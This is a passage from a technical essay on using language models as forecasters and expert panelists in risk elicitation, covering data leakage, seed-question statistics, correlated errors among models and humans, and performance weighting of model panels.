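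Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of an open model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed from one copy's documents. A single document containing the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With the most documents, the gain was 0.128 on the fifth of questions that the copy trained without outcomes got most wrong, and 0.010 on the fifth it answered best. Leakage therefore helps most on questions where an honest expert should give a wide range, although the formula predicted too large a gain on the very hardest questions.

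Memory can also lower a score. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) reports that confident but false recall harms forecasts more than no recall. So an analyst who uses old questions cannot even assume that the score is an upper limit on the model's ability.

### Telling the model to forget

The simplest remedy, telling the model to use only what was known before a certain date, does not seem to stop it from recalling later data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and say whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% of the time after. On quarters after its real knowledge cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

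Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried the instruction on nine models and more than 470 forecasting questions. Models did much better on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. The later questions may have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data did not cover it. The two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. Some of DeepSeek's lead may come from general knowledge of late 2024 rather than from the answers, but the instruction was supposed to stop it from using either.

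Reading the model's reasoning does not reveal leakage. In Li and colleagues' audit, almost 99% of the reasoning written by models trained to reason at length did not mention anything after the imposed date, yet those models had larger gaps than the others. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also warns that the absence of such references cannot rule out leakage, and that larger models are at greater risk because they memorize more.

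Hiding names and dates doesn't help when the model can infer them from the remaining content. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, places, dates and numbers from a furniture company's earnings call, and GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. *MemTrial* (2026) tests models that allocate investments. With the dates hidden, GPT-4.1-mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month before its training cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points per month afterwards.

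### Withholding or filtering search

Turning off web search stops the model from looking up the answers, but it may still have learned them in training. If the model will be allowed to search when it answers the hazard question, testing it without search also means scoring a different system from the one the analyst will use.

Many researchers compromise by letting the model search only for pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus. With the date filter on, Google returned at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo for 55%. This happened because website owners had updated old pages, sidebars linked to recent news, and some pages carried the wrong date. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea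 would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023.

On 93 questions with such leaks, an open OpenAI model had a Brier score of 0.24 when it read only clean pages and 0.11 when it read the worst leaks. It also scored 0.24 with no pages, so the clean pages did not help. A language model sorted the pages, and it matched human judges' severity ratings only 76% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain.

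El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen archive of the web. That keeps out later edits to pages, but a present-day search engine can still leak later information through its ranking. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to the years before 2020 and got pages about American electoral politics. Few people would have made that connection before the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

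### Answers the model cannot have read

A better approach is to use questions whose answers appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues caution that companies publish cutoffs as guidance for users, not guarantees. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, though this could have been a guess based on earlier reports of the plan. Companies also add recent facts to the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Using only answers that appeared after the model's release is safer, provided those instructions do not change, but it leaves fewer questions.

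The way an analyst picks questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the scoring will take place in 2025 can answer "no" without knowing anything about her health, because a "yes" could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Questions written from old news are biased in a related way, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. An analyst who writes cybersecurity seed questions from last year's headlines will get a set in which attacks are too common.

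Questions that nobody can answer yet avoid these problems. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, spent six months having models estimate sixteen American economic indicators every hour until the official release. On their main score, GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists. When the researchers let a model continue for five days after a release, its estimates jumped to the published figure, so a seed question can become contaminated almost as soon as its answer is published. The models gave single values, but an analyst could ask for quantiles in the same way. However, the analyst must wait for the answers, and a question that resolves within weeks may have little in common with a slow or rare hazard.

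Unpublished measurements, such as a hospital group's incident log or a laboratory's latest results, can immediately supply seed questions that neither a model nor an outside specialist has seen. But such data are scarce, and sending the questions to a company's model reveals them to the company. The data also tend to come from a single organisation or measurement campaign, which creates a separate problem, discussed below.

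### Testing for memory

When an analyst has to use older questions, some tests can show whether the model is reciting. Lorenz and Fritz asked models to predict the share of hacking tasks that various AI systems solved on a benchmark called Cybench, given the other systems' results. Because some of those results might have been in the training data, they also asked for the figures with no other information. The average error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1. They then repeated the first test using only systems whose results appeared after each model's training cutoff. The errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points, not significantly worse than in the first test, although this left only 11 systems for one model and 8 for the other. Together, the tests are fairly good evidence that the models were not reciting. Lorenz and Fritz could not rule out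 contamination in their repeat of the ice-sheet study, which experts completed years before either cutoff.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes checking whether a model's forecasts are more accurate on the items it is more likely to recall. Both methods share a weakness that Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out. A failed attempt at recall does not prove that the model has no memory of the answer, because the model might recall it when prompted differently.

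The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that this is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge goes stale gradually. Memorized answers should stop abruptly at the cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden drop in performance there. They found one for GPT-5.5, equal to 0.078 on the Brier score. They found no significant leakage in five other models that the usual check had flagged, but their tests could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.05 to 0.10. The test needs hundreds of dated questions, so it can screen a large question bank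 but not a set of ten seeds.

I would not be comfortable giving weight to a model on the strength of a memory test alone.

 Seeds whose answers did not exist when the company released the model are much stronger support.

### Ten seeds for a person, a thousand for a model

People rarely answer more than 20 seeds, while a model can answer thousands, and calibration scores from such unequal sets are not comparable.

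Suppose a model's 90% ranges contain the truth for 850 of 1,000 seeds, its misses fall equally above and below the ranges, and its medians are unbiased. Its calibration score is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A person whose ranges miss the truth for 4 of 10 seeds, also split evenly, scores 0.10, about 5,000 times higher despite much worse coverage.

A large seed set also exaggerates small differences between models. A second model with 86% coverage on 1,000 seeds would score about 0.001, more than fifty times the first model's score. Yet a gap of one percentage point in coverage could easily be due to chance.

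Cooke recommends using the smaller number of questions in the formula for both experts and leaving the observed shares as they are. With N = 10, the model's score rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.97. This puts the two in the right order, but the model's score is now too high for a fair comparison. Its shares come from 1,000 answers, so chance has little effect on them, while no one who answers ten seeds can score above 0.83. If the model had answered only ten seeds, its score would have averaged about 0.41, and even a perfectly calibrated expert would have averaged 0.44.

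The analyst can make the comparison fairer by drawing many random sets of ten from the model's answers, scoring each set and averaging the results. Better still, the person and the model should answer the same questions with the same evidence, before either could know the answers. The analyst should also report coverage with its margin of error. The model's 85% is accurate to within about two points either way, while the person's six hits in ten are compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 26% to 88%.

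### Seeds that move together

A large set of seeds may provide much less evidence than its size suggests. The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, but analysts often ask for the same quantity in several regions or years. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different part of the world. If 2016 was unexpectedly violent everywhere, most of the true values would land in experts' upper bins. An expert with reasonable ranges would then look badly calibrated because of a single surprise.

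Calleo works out how large this effect is. With independent seeds, the chi-square distribution behind the calibration score is that of a sum of three squared standard normal variables. When seeds share a driver, the statistic 2N·I(s; p) approaches a weighted sum,

λ₁ξ₁² + λ₂ξ₂² + λ₃ξ₃²,

where the ξ's are independent standard normal variables. Positive dependence makes every λ at least 1 and some larger. The statistic then tends to be too big, and the calibration score too small, for every calibrated expert. The average of the three λ's is the design effect δ, and the effective number of seed questions is

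N_eff = N / δ.

To calculate δ, Calleo takes the percentile of the expert's distribution at which each truth falls, converts it to a normal scale, and assumes a correlation ρᵢⱼ between seeds i and j. Then

δ = 1 + ⅓ Σₘ gₘκₘ, with κₘ = (1/N) Σ ρᵢⱼᵐ,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different seeds. The weights gₘ depend only on which quantiles the analyst asks for. For 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the first three are about 0.81, 0.64 and 0.45. If 20 seeds all have a correlation of 0.25 with one another, δ is about 2.6, so they are worth about 8 independent seeds.

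Adding more seeds of the same kind soon stops helping. If every correlation is at least ρ_min, the effective number of seeds stays below 3.684/ρ_min, no matter how many are used. With correlations of 0.25, this limit is about 15, and the full formula gives an effective number of about 12 for a thousand seeds. This matters for models because the easy way to write a thousand seeds is to take them all from one database.

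The simplest correction replaces N with N_eff in the calibration score. Existing software for the Classical Model offers the same correction as an option called calibration power, which analysts had used as a rule of thumb to soften very low scores. Calleo also gives more exact versions that simulate correlated seeds.

In simulations with fairly strong dependence, the ordinary score fell below 0.05 for 10% of perfectly calibrated experts with 10 seed questions, 26% with 30 and 62% with 100. The worst case was 68%. The corrected scores removed most of the excess low scores. Among calibrated experts, the ordinary score also penalized those who knew little the most, because experts who know more about the common driver are less surprised by it.

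Calleo then reanalysed 45 published studies with 453 experts. Assuming a design effect of 2 in every study reduced the share of experts with a calibration score below 0.05 from 75% to 52.5%. Weights changed less, because they usually go to the one or two best-calibrated experts, whose order stays the same. A design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5% of the weight in 29% of the studies, and a design effect of 2 did so in 44%. Calleo had to assume these design effects because most of the studies did not record how their seeds were related.

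Three studies did have enough detail for an estimate, and their 21, 18 and 20 seeds were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. In the political violence study, every expert who had answered all the seeds still looked poorly calibrated or close to it. In a study of oil and economic growth, the best expert's score rose from 0.011 to 0.107. The estimates depend on how the analyst defines similarity between seeds and how far the analyst assumes the dependence extends. Under other reasonable choices, the 21 seeds were equivalent to from 8 to 15 independent ones.

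If all the true values are higher than an expert expected, the expert may be biased or the world may have been unusual, and no such method can distinguish the two from one set of answers. Past data on the same quantities would help, because they show how strongly the quantities move together. It does not matter here whether a model has read those data, because the analyst uses them only to measure the correlation.

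The corrected score is a more valid measure of the evidence, but it did not produce better weights. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts and tested the pools on new questions, using a proper score on which equal weights score 1 and lower is better. With no cut-off and strong dependence, the ordinary weights scored 0.83 and the corrected ones 0.86 in a panel where half the experts were miscalibrated, and 0.81 and 0.83 in a mostly calibrated panel. The ordinary score penalizes all experts too heavily, but it penalizes bad ones the most, and discarding a few good ones does little harm if other good ones remain. An analyst should therefore use the correction to decide whether a model meets a standard, or to compare scores from different seed sets, but should not expect it to improve the pooled estimate.

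Calleo's results also weaken some of the evidence for performance weights. Tests on held-back seeds usually split the seeds at random, so related seeds end up in both the weighting set and the test set. An expert who happened to be right about a violent year gets weight for it and then does well on the held-back questions about the same year. Keeping related seeds in the same set would make the test stricter. It would also help when testing a model, because one leaked report may contain the answers to a whole group of seeds.

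### How long a score lasts

A score applies to the whole system tested, which is a version of a base model with a particular prompt, persona, search tool and reasoning setting. Changing any of these can change the coverage, as the tests of search and reasoning effort showed. Paleka and colleagues report that most companies keep the weights of a named version fixed. But companies can revise its standing instructions, and the web it searches changes every day.

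New model versions come out faster than good seed questions can be found. Zhao and colleagues spent six months testing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on unreleased figures and published the results in August 2026. That same month, Zhang and Stadie published tests of the newer GPT-5.5, with Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. An older model's scores can't be assumed to hold for its successor, because newer models are not always better calibrated.

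Seed questions, like scores, go out of date as new models are released. GPT-5.4 has a documented training cutoff of August 2025 and GPT-5.5 one of December 2025, so a figure published in October 2025 is a suitable seed for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 may have seen it in training. Li and colleagues note that the most capable models usually have the latest cutoffs and therefore the fewest usable questions. Comparing several models on the same questions is harder still, because the answers must be newer than the latest cutoff among them.

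An analyst who keeps using models therefore needs new seeds regularly. Official statistics are the most practical source, because agencies announce release dates in advance and publish every month. Each new version of a model can answer the next batch before the analyst gives it any weight. Of Zhao and colleagues' sixteen indicators, four concern housing and six concern spending and prices, so one month's releases provide less evidence than sixteen independent seeds would. Waiting several months makes the score more reliable but leaves less time to use it before the next version replaces the model.

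## Whether several models count as several experts

An analyst who has tested one model on good seed questions can cheaply add nine more. How much they improve the estimate depends on how much their mistakes differ, because averaging more models does not remove a mistake they all make.

### The effective number of experts

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantities. Each expert's errors average zero and have variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. When the analyst averages the estimates, the variance of the resulting error has one term for each expert and one for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

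(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

The average of m independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

As n grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. The result goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which studies jointly normal errors and calls the upper bounds "remarkably low". The correlations in this table are illustrative, not measured.

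| Correlation of errors | Five experts | Twenty experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For the ransomware question, suppose each expert's estimate of the success rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Averaging the estimates of five independent experts would reduce this to 4.5 points. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five estimates reduces it only to 7.7 points, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 7.1. At that correlation, the second expert adds a third as much information as an independent one would, and the fifth adds about a fifteenth as much. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar floor on error for language models whose answers are either right or wrong.

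The formula can still overcount experts. A correlation ignores each expert's average error, so it doesn't reflect a bias they all share. If five models put every attack rate 10 points too low and otherwise erred independently, the correlation would be zero and the formula would count them as five experts, even though their average would still be 10 points too low.

### Dependence among human experts

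Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, looked for shared errors in 28 early panels from the Delft database. For each seed question, they recorded only whether each expert's median was above or below the true value, then correlated these signs between experts. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight experts on how material from a nuclear accident would disperse, so by the formula they were worth about 1.6 independent experts. Among five investment managers forecasting office rents, the average was 0.32, making them worth about 2.2 independent experts.

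On 8 of the 23 seed questions, all eight experts on the dispersion panel guessed too low. If they had erred independently, each with the same tendency to guess low, this would be expected on fewer than one question. The correlation between the signs of their errors also ignores the size of those errors. If errors were normal and the medians unbiased, a correlation of 0.55 between signs would imply one of about 0.76 between the errors themselves, and the panel would be equivalent to even fewer independent experts.

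Kallen and Cooke nevertheless thought the dependence was weaker than many people would have expected, because their test rejected independence in only about half of the panels. But most of the other panels had too few seeds for the test to be informative. Among the panels with a test result, the test rejected independence in 12 of the 14 with at least 14 seeds and in none of the 12 with fewer.

*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) covered every study then in the database. Correlations between different experts' errors were more common than correlations among one expert's errors on different questions. In the studies where experts' errors were correlated, methods that accounted for this gave better forecasts. Cooke and colleagues respond to this work and a 2018 sequel by pointing out that very few experts show large error correlations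 between questions. That concerns one expert's errors across questions, so it does not rebut the finding that different experts share errors. Their scrambling test also cannot settle whether experts share errors, because it reassigns answers among experts but keeps all the panel's answers to each question together.

### How often models make the same mistake

The largest study of models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). It uses two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one with 349 models and the other, called Helm, with 71. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often their answers matched. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if the models had chosen at random. In the larger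 collection, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

More accurate models agree on their errors more often. In the regression for Helm, a pair in which both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average agrees on errors about 13 points more often than an average pair. A shared developer adds only 2 points. In the larger collection, the same difference in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared developer nearly 7 and a shared architecture nearly 8.

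The questions may explain part of the similarity in strong models' errors. Those that accurate models still get wrong may have one very tempting wrong option. Some may also have mistakes in the answer key, in which case two models that both chose the right answer would count as sharing an error. Either would make strong models look more alike even if they had no common flaw in what they had learned.

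Shared errors also limit majority votes in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose that model's answer. Correlated errors explain only part of the gap between the vote and the best model, because weaker models also had votes and choosing the best of 15 after seeing the results slightly overstates its accuracy.

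*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families (groups of related models, usually from one developer) judge whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and no way of weighting them could raise that number to three. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' correctness on the same questions was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, and the paper puts the effective number of voters at 2.86.

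That last figure comes from a different formula, which for equal correlations reduces to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ²]. Squaring the correlation shrinks it, which makes the panel look more diverse. With a correlation of 0.53, Clemen and Winkler's measure gives the 17 models an effective number of about 1.8. Analysts should check which formula each paper used before comparing effective numbers across papers.

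Most of this evidence concerns choices between fixed answers, but a risk analyst needs evidence about errors in numerical estimates. The closest is from Kim and colleagues, who had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. But any error in the human rating affects every model's difference, so the models' own errors probably correlate less strongly.

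The same problem is more serious for forecasts of events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and concluded that the three amount to one noisy oracle. It compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The error of a forecast is usually the gap between the stated probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, so two forecasters' errors can be correlated just because they forecast the same events. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two forecasters estimate them with independent errors of about 10 percentage points. Their errors measured against outcomes would have a correlation of 0.94, although their mistakes have nothing in common. Correlations as high as those between the models are therefore poor evidence of shared mistakes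 without human forecasts of the same questions for comparison.

### Why models err alike

Companies train their models on much the same web pages, books and papers. If most pages about ransomware repeat one security firm's inflated figure, every model is likely to learn it. Gürdal and Torul looked for signs of this in *Silicon Experts* (2026) by comparing 15 models with panels of leading economists on 885 propositions about economic policy. The models usually matched the majority view on settled questions and did much worse where the economists disagreed. The answers of 13 models also leaned slightly towards the views of Nobel laureates, as one would expect if the models had learned from text that quotes famous economists more often.

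Models can also share errors because they were trained on other models' outputs. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, and more and more of the web is machine-written. Such training can pass on arbitrary mistakes that appear in no human text. Kim and colleagues found that on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. One may have learned from the other's answers, or both may be versions of the same model. An analyst choosing models by company name would have counted them as two experts.

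Companies also tune their models in similar ways after the main training, to make them helpful and cautious. In Gürdal and Torul's data, the economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time and the models 0.1%. Gürdal and Torul attribute the models' tendency to avoid extreme positions to tuning. In risk elicitation, a shared tendency like this could push every model's answer towards the middle of the scale, and adding more models would not correct it. Earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues found that a single model's answers vary less after tuning on human ratings, and that changing the prompt or temperature does not restore the variety.

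Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. Doing so would require training models that differ in only one respect, such as their training text. Until then, choosing models from different families is a reasonable first step, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and the larger of two Qwen models, from Alibaba, made the most similar errors of any two models tested. The two Qwen models' errors were less alike. Replacing one model's judgment with a second stage of checking helped most, by 10 points, where the errors of the two overlapped least, and by only 3 points where they overlapped most. With six arrangements and two judges, this evidence is only suggestive, but it favours measuring the overlap in errors over inferring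 it from the models' families.

### Personas and base models

Giving one base model several personas is the easiest way to build a panel, but the evidence suggests it adds very little. Lorenz and Fritz gave the same five security personas to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 and had them answer the questions from a human study of AI-assisted ransomware. Before discussion, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After a model acting as facilitator circulated a summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between base models was still 4.4 points.

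The content of the personas also mattered little. On a related set of questions about malware, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" moved the panel's estimates by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Two panels of human experts differed by 16.6 points on the same questions.

Changing the base model is better than changing the persona, but two models can still make the same mistake. For one question, the briefing sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts estimated the size of a payment when there is one. On each of two models from different companies, four of the five personas started instead from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing. The mistake was understandable because the wording allowed this reading.

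Discussion then made the Opus panel worse. Only one of its personas had read the question as the human experts did, and it started at $575,000. The facilitator pointed out in a summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, and the persona cut its figure to $275,000 because the estimate was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate and correctly explained why the others were lower. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist started within 6% of $550,000.

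An analyst should therefore keep the first-round answers. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. The narrow final range among the Opus personas reflected a search for agreement, not new information about ransoms.

### Counting the same opinion twice

A model and a human expert can also share errors because the model was trained on the expert's work. Suppose an analyst asks six glaciologists about an ice sheet and adds a model whose training data include their papers. If the model's answer largely restates those papers, the analyst counts the glaciologists' opinion twice, and the pooled estimate wrongly appears to have support from two independent sources. For example, if the analyst gives the model half the weight and 60% of its answer comes from the papers, the glaciologists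 effectively have 80% of the weight.

Delphi's anonymity limits the influence of famous experts, but a model can bring that influence back through its training text. The lean towards Nobel laureates that Gürdal and Torul measured was small, between 0.7 and 3.0 percentage points. The lean could be larger in a narrow specialty where one research group has written most of the papers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

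Pooling a model's answer with the experts' answers as if the model had reached it separately is a mistake, because the model has read the experts' papers. The reading itself is acceptable. Human experts read one another's papers too, and a model may combine them well or notice evidence that the panel has missed.

A model may also have read an earlier elicitation of the quantity the analyst is asking about. If the analyst then treats its answer as confirmation of the old result, the first panel's judgment may be counted twice. Lorenz and Fritz's models may have read the original ice-sheet study, which included the experts' estimates for 2300. The two researchers' suggestion that projections to 2300 go well beyond anything a model could plausibly have memorised is therefore weak. Better evidence against simple recitation is that both models put the median sea-level contribution for 2050 under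 high warming at about half the human experts' figure.

Gürdal and Torul tested for this kind of memory by checking whether a model's agreement with the economists dropped suddenly for polls after its cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped at the cutoff (p = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's did not change significantly. Neither result is conclusive, but they show that an analyst cannot assume all models depend equally on old polls. The cleanest remedy is to use a model whose cutoff falls before the first panel published its results, though this does not address the papers that the experts published over the previous twenty years.

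### What scores and agreement cannot show

Scores in the Classical Model do not measure whether experts make the same mistakes, because the analyst calculates calibration separately for each expert. Suppose five models answer ten seed questions and each has the best possible bin counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. In one panel, all five miss the same two questions. In another, no two models miss the same question, so every true value lies inside four of the five ranges. Every model has a calibration score of 0.83 in both panels, but pooling can correct the mistakes only in the second.

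Van Rooij (2005), in *Performance of Expert Judgement Methods with Expert Modelling*, notes that an expert's weight before normalisation depends only on that expert's characteristics. Kallen and Cooke found no significant relation between dependence and calibration in the human panels they studied, so good scores are not evidence that a panel's errors are independent.

Performance weights can reward duplication. In the earlier example with ten seeds, a security specialist had 48% of the weight and an overconfident model 52%. If the analyst enters the same model five times under different personas, and all five give the same answers, each copy earns the full score. Together they get 84% of the weight, although the four extra copies add no information about the hazard. Equal weights have the same problem, since the model's share rises from a half to five sixths.

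To find shared errors, the analyst has to compare the experts' errors question by question, which takes many seeds. With ten independent seeds, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.86. With a thousand seeds, the range narrows to about 0.45 to 0.55. Models can answer enough seeds for an analyst to measure the correlation well.

Without such measurements, it is tempting to take agreement as a sign of accuracy. If two panelists' errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, their answers typically differ by

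d = σ√[2(1 − ρ)].

The analyst sees only d, and so cannot tell small, independent errors from large, highly correlated ones. A difference of 2.4 points, like the one between personas, would result from independent errors of about 1.7 points or from errors of 10 points with a correlation of 0.97.

Even a small chance that models share a source greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. Suppose five models judge whether a hospital's defences would stop an attack, each is right 70% of the time, and the analyst starts with even odds. If the models err independently and all five say the defences would hold, the probability that they are right is 98.6%. A 10% chance that all five are repeating one source lowers this to 87%. A 50% chance lowers it to 74%, close to the 70% from a single model.

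*Majority rules*, a review of research on how people combine opinions, found that participants consistently failed to allow for correlation between their informants, even in an experiment where some of them were told that the forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8. A decision-maker will probably give far too much weight to ten matching answers from ten companies' models.

### Experts share textbooks too

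Defenders of AI panels can fairly reply that human experts also learn from the same textbooks, attend the same conferences and analyse the same data. Van Rooij gives the example of a panel split evenly between academics and practitioners, where the members of each half may be correlated with one another. The measured correlations among human experts support this point. The table applies the formula to a panel of five using each measured correlation, so that results from panels of different sizes can be compared.

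| Panel | What the researchers correlated | Average correlation | Worth of five such experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment managers, Kallen and Cooke | Above or below the truth | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| Nuclear dispersion experts, Kallen and Cooke | Above or below the truth | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| Image models from different families, *Hidden Clones* | Right or wrong | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Models rating résumés, Kim and colleagues | Gap from a human rating | 0.65 | 1.4 |
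| Three models forecasting events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecast errors | 0.77 | 1.2 |

These figures do not show that models are much more alike than human experts. The dispersion experts were about as dependent on one another as image models from different families, and both of the higher figures for models include a factor that would also raise the correlation among people. The rows also measure different things on different questions, so they are not enough to determine which group is more alike.

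There is some direct evidence that models are more alike than people are, though not on risk. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. Creative tasks have no correct answers, so the study shows a lack of variety rather than shared error. But analysts add panelists in the hope of gaining variety.

An analyst can learn more about why human experts might agree than about why models might. A glaciologist can say who trained them, which satellite record they rely on and whether they worked with another panelist, and the analyst can recruit someone with a different background. Few companies disclose their models' training data, and a model's own description of that data is not reliable. Even an accurate list of sources would be of limited help, because there is no separate body of text comparable to the internet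 on which to train a more independent model.

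## Combining AI and human judgments in one estimate

An analyst who has scored a panel and measured how far its errors overlap still has to decide how much weight to give each answer. The analyst can draw on decades of studies of human panels but only a few recent experiments with language models, and only some of those experiments include people.

### Performance weights on panels of models

The most direct test is Zheng and Zhang's *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026). It used multiple-choice questions from two AI benchmarks, MMLU (four options per question) and the harder MMLU-Pro (up to ten). Each model gave a probability for every option. In each subject, a random 20% of the questions were seeds for weighting the models, and the other 80% were the targets. The results are averages over five random splits.

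One panel had three leading models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. A second panel added four models, most of them weaker. For a third, Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts to the three leading models. These experts were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The table gives the percentage of target questions that each method got right.

| Panel and exam | Equal weights | Weights from seeds | Best single model |
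|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, MMLU | 93.9 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Three models, MMLU-Pro | 86.0 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Seven models, MMLU | 92.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| Seven models, MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Three models and five planted experts, MMLU-Pro economics | 67.4 | 88.9 | Not reported |

Weighting barely mattered among similar models. Zheng and Zhang call the three-model panel homogeneous, which is only roughly true on MMLU and false on MMLU-Pro, where Claude got 87.8% right and GPT-5.4 got 73.6%. The two-point gain on MMLU-Pro probably comes from giving GPT-5.4's answers less weight.

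In the seven-model panel on MMLU-Pro, weighting recovered the accuracy that the average lost by including weaker models, but the weighted pool was no more accurate than Claude alone. The pool's probabilities were better, however. It was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude. A risk analyst may value having fewer confident errors more than an extra percentage point of accuracy.

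The gain with planted experts is the largest but also the least surprising, because these experts failed on the economics seeds in the same way as on the economics targets. Simpler weights captured most of the benefit. Weighting by the share of seeds answered correctly gave 85.8%, and giving each model one weight for all subjects gave 84.7%. A model that did well on every seed but badly on the target would have kept its full weight under any of these rules.

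Separate weights for each subject also need enough seeds. With five seeds per subject, the seven-model panel on MMLU-Pro reached 85.9% accuracy using separate weights and 86.5% using a single weight per model. With fifty seeds per subject, separate weights reached 87.4%.

### How this rule differs from the Classical Model

Zheng and Zhang call their method Cooke weighting, but it shares little with the Classical Model beyond the use of seeds. If sᵢ is the average logarithm of the probability that model i gave to the right answers, its weight is

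wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).

Each model's weight is proportional to exp(sᵢ), the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers. On the MMLU-Pro targets, the average log losses (−sᵢ) were 0.605 for Claude, 0.778 for Gemini and 1.151 for GPT-5.4. If the models had these same scores on the seed questions, their weights would be about 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24, not far from a third each. The weights can be very unequal only if a model gives tiny probabilities to right answers. A model that guessed evenly among ten options would still get a tenth of the weight of a perfect one.

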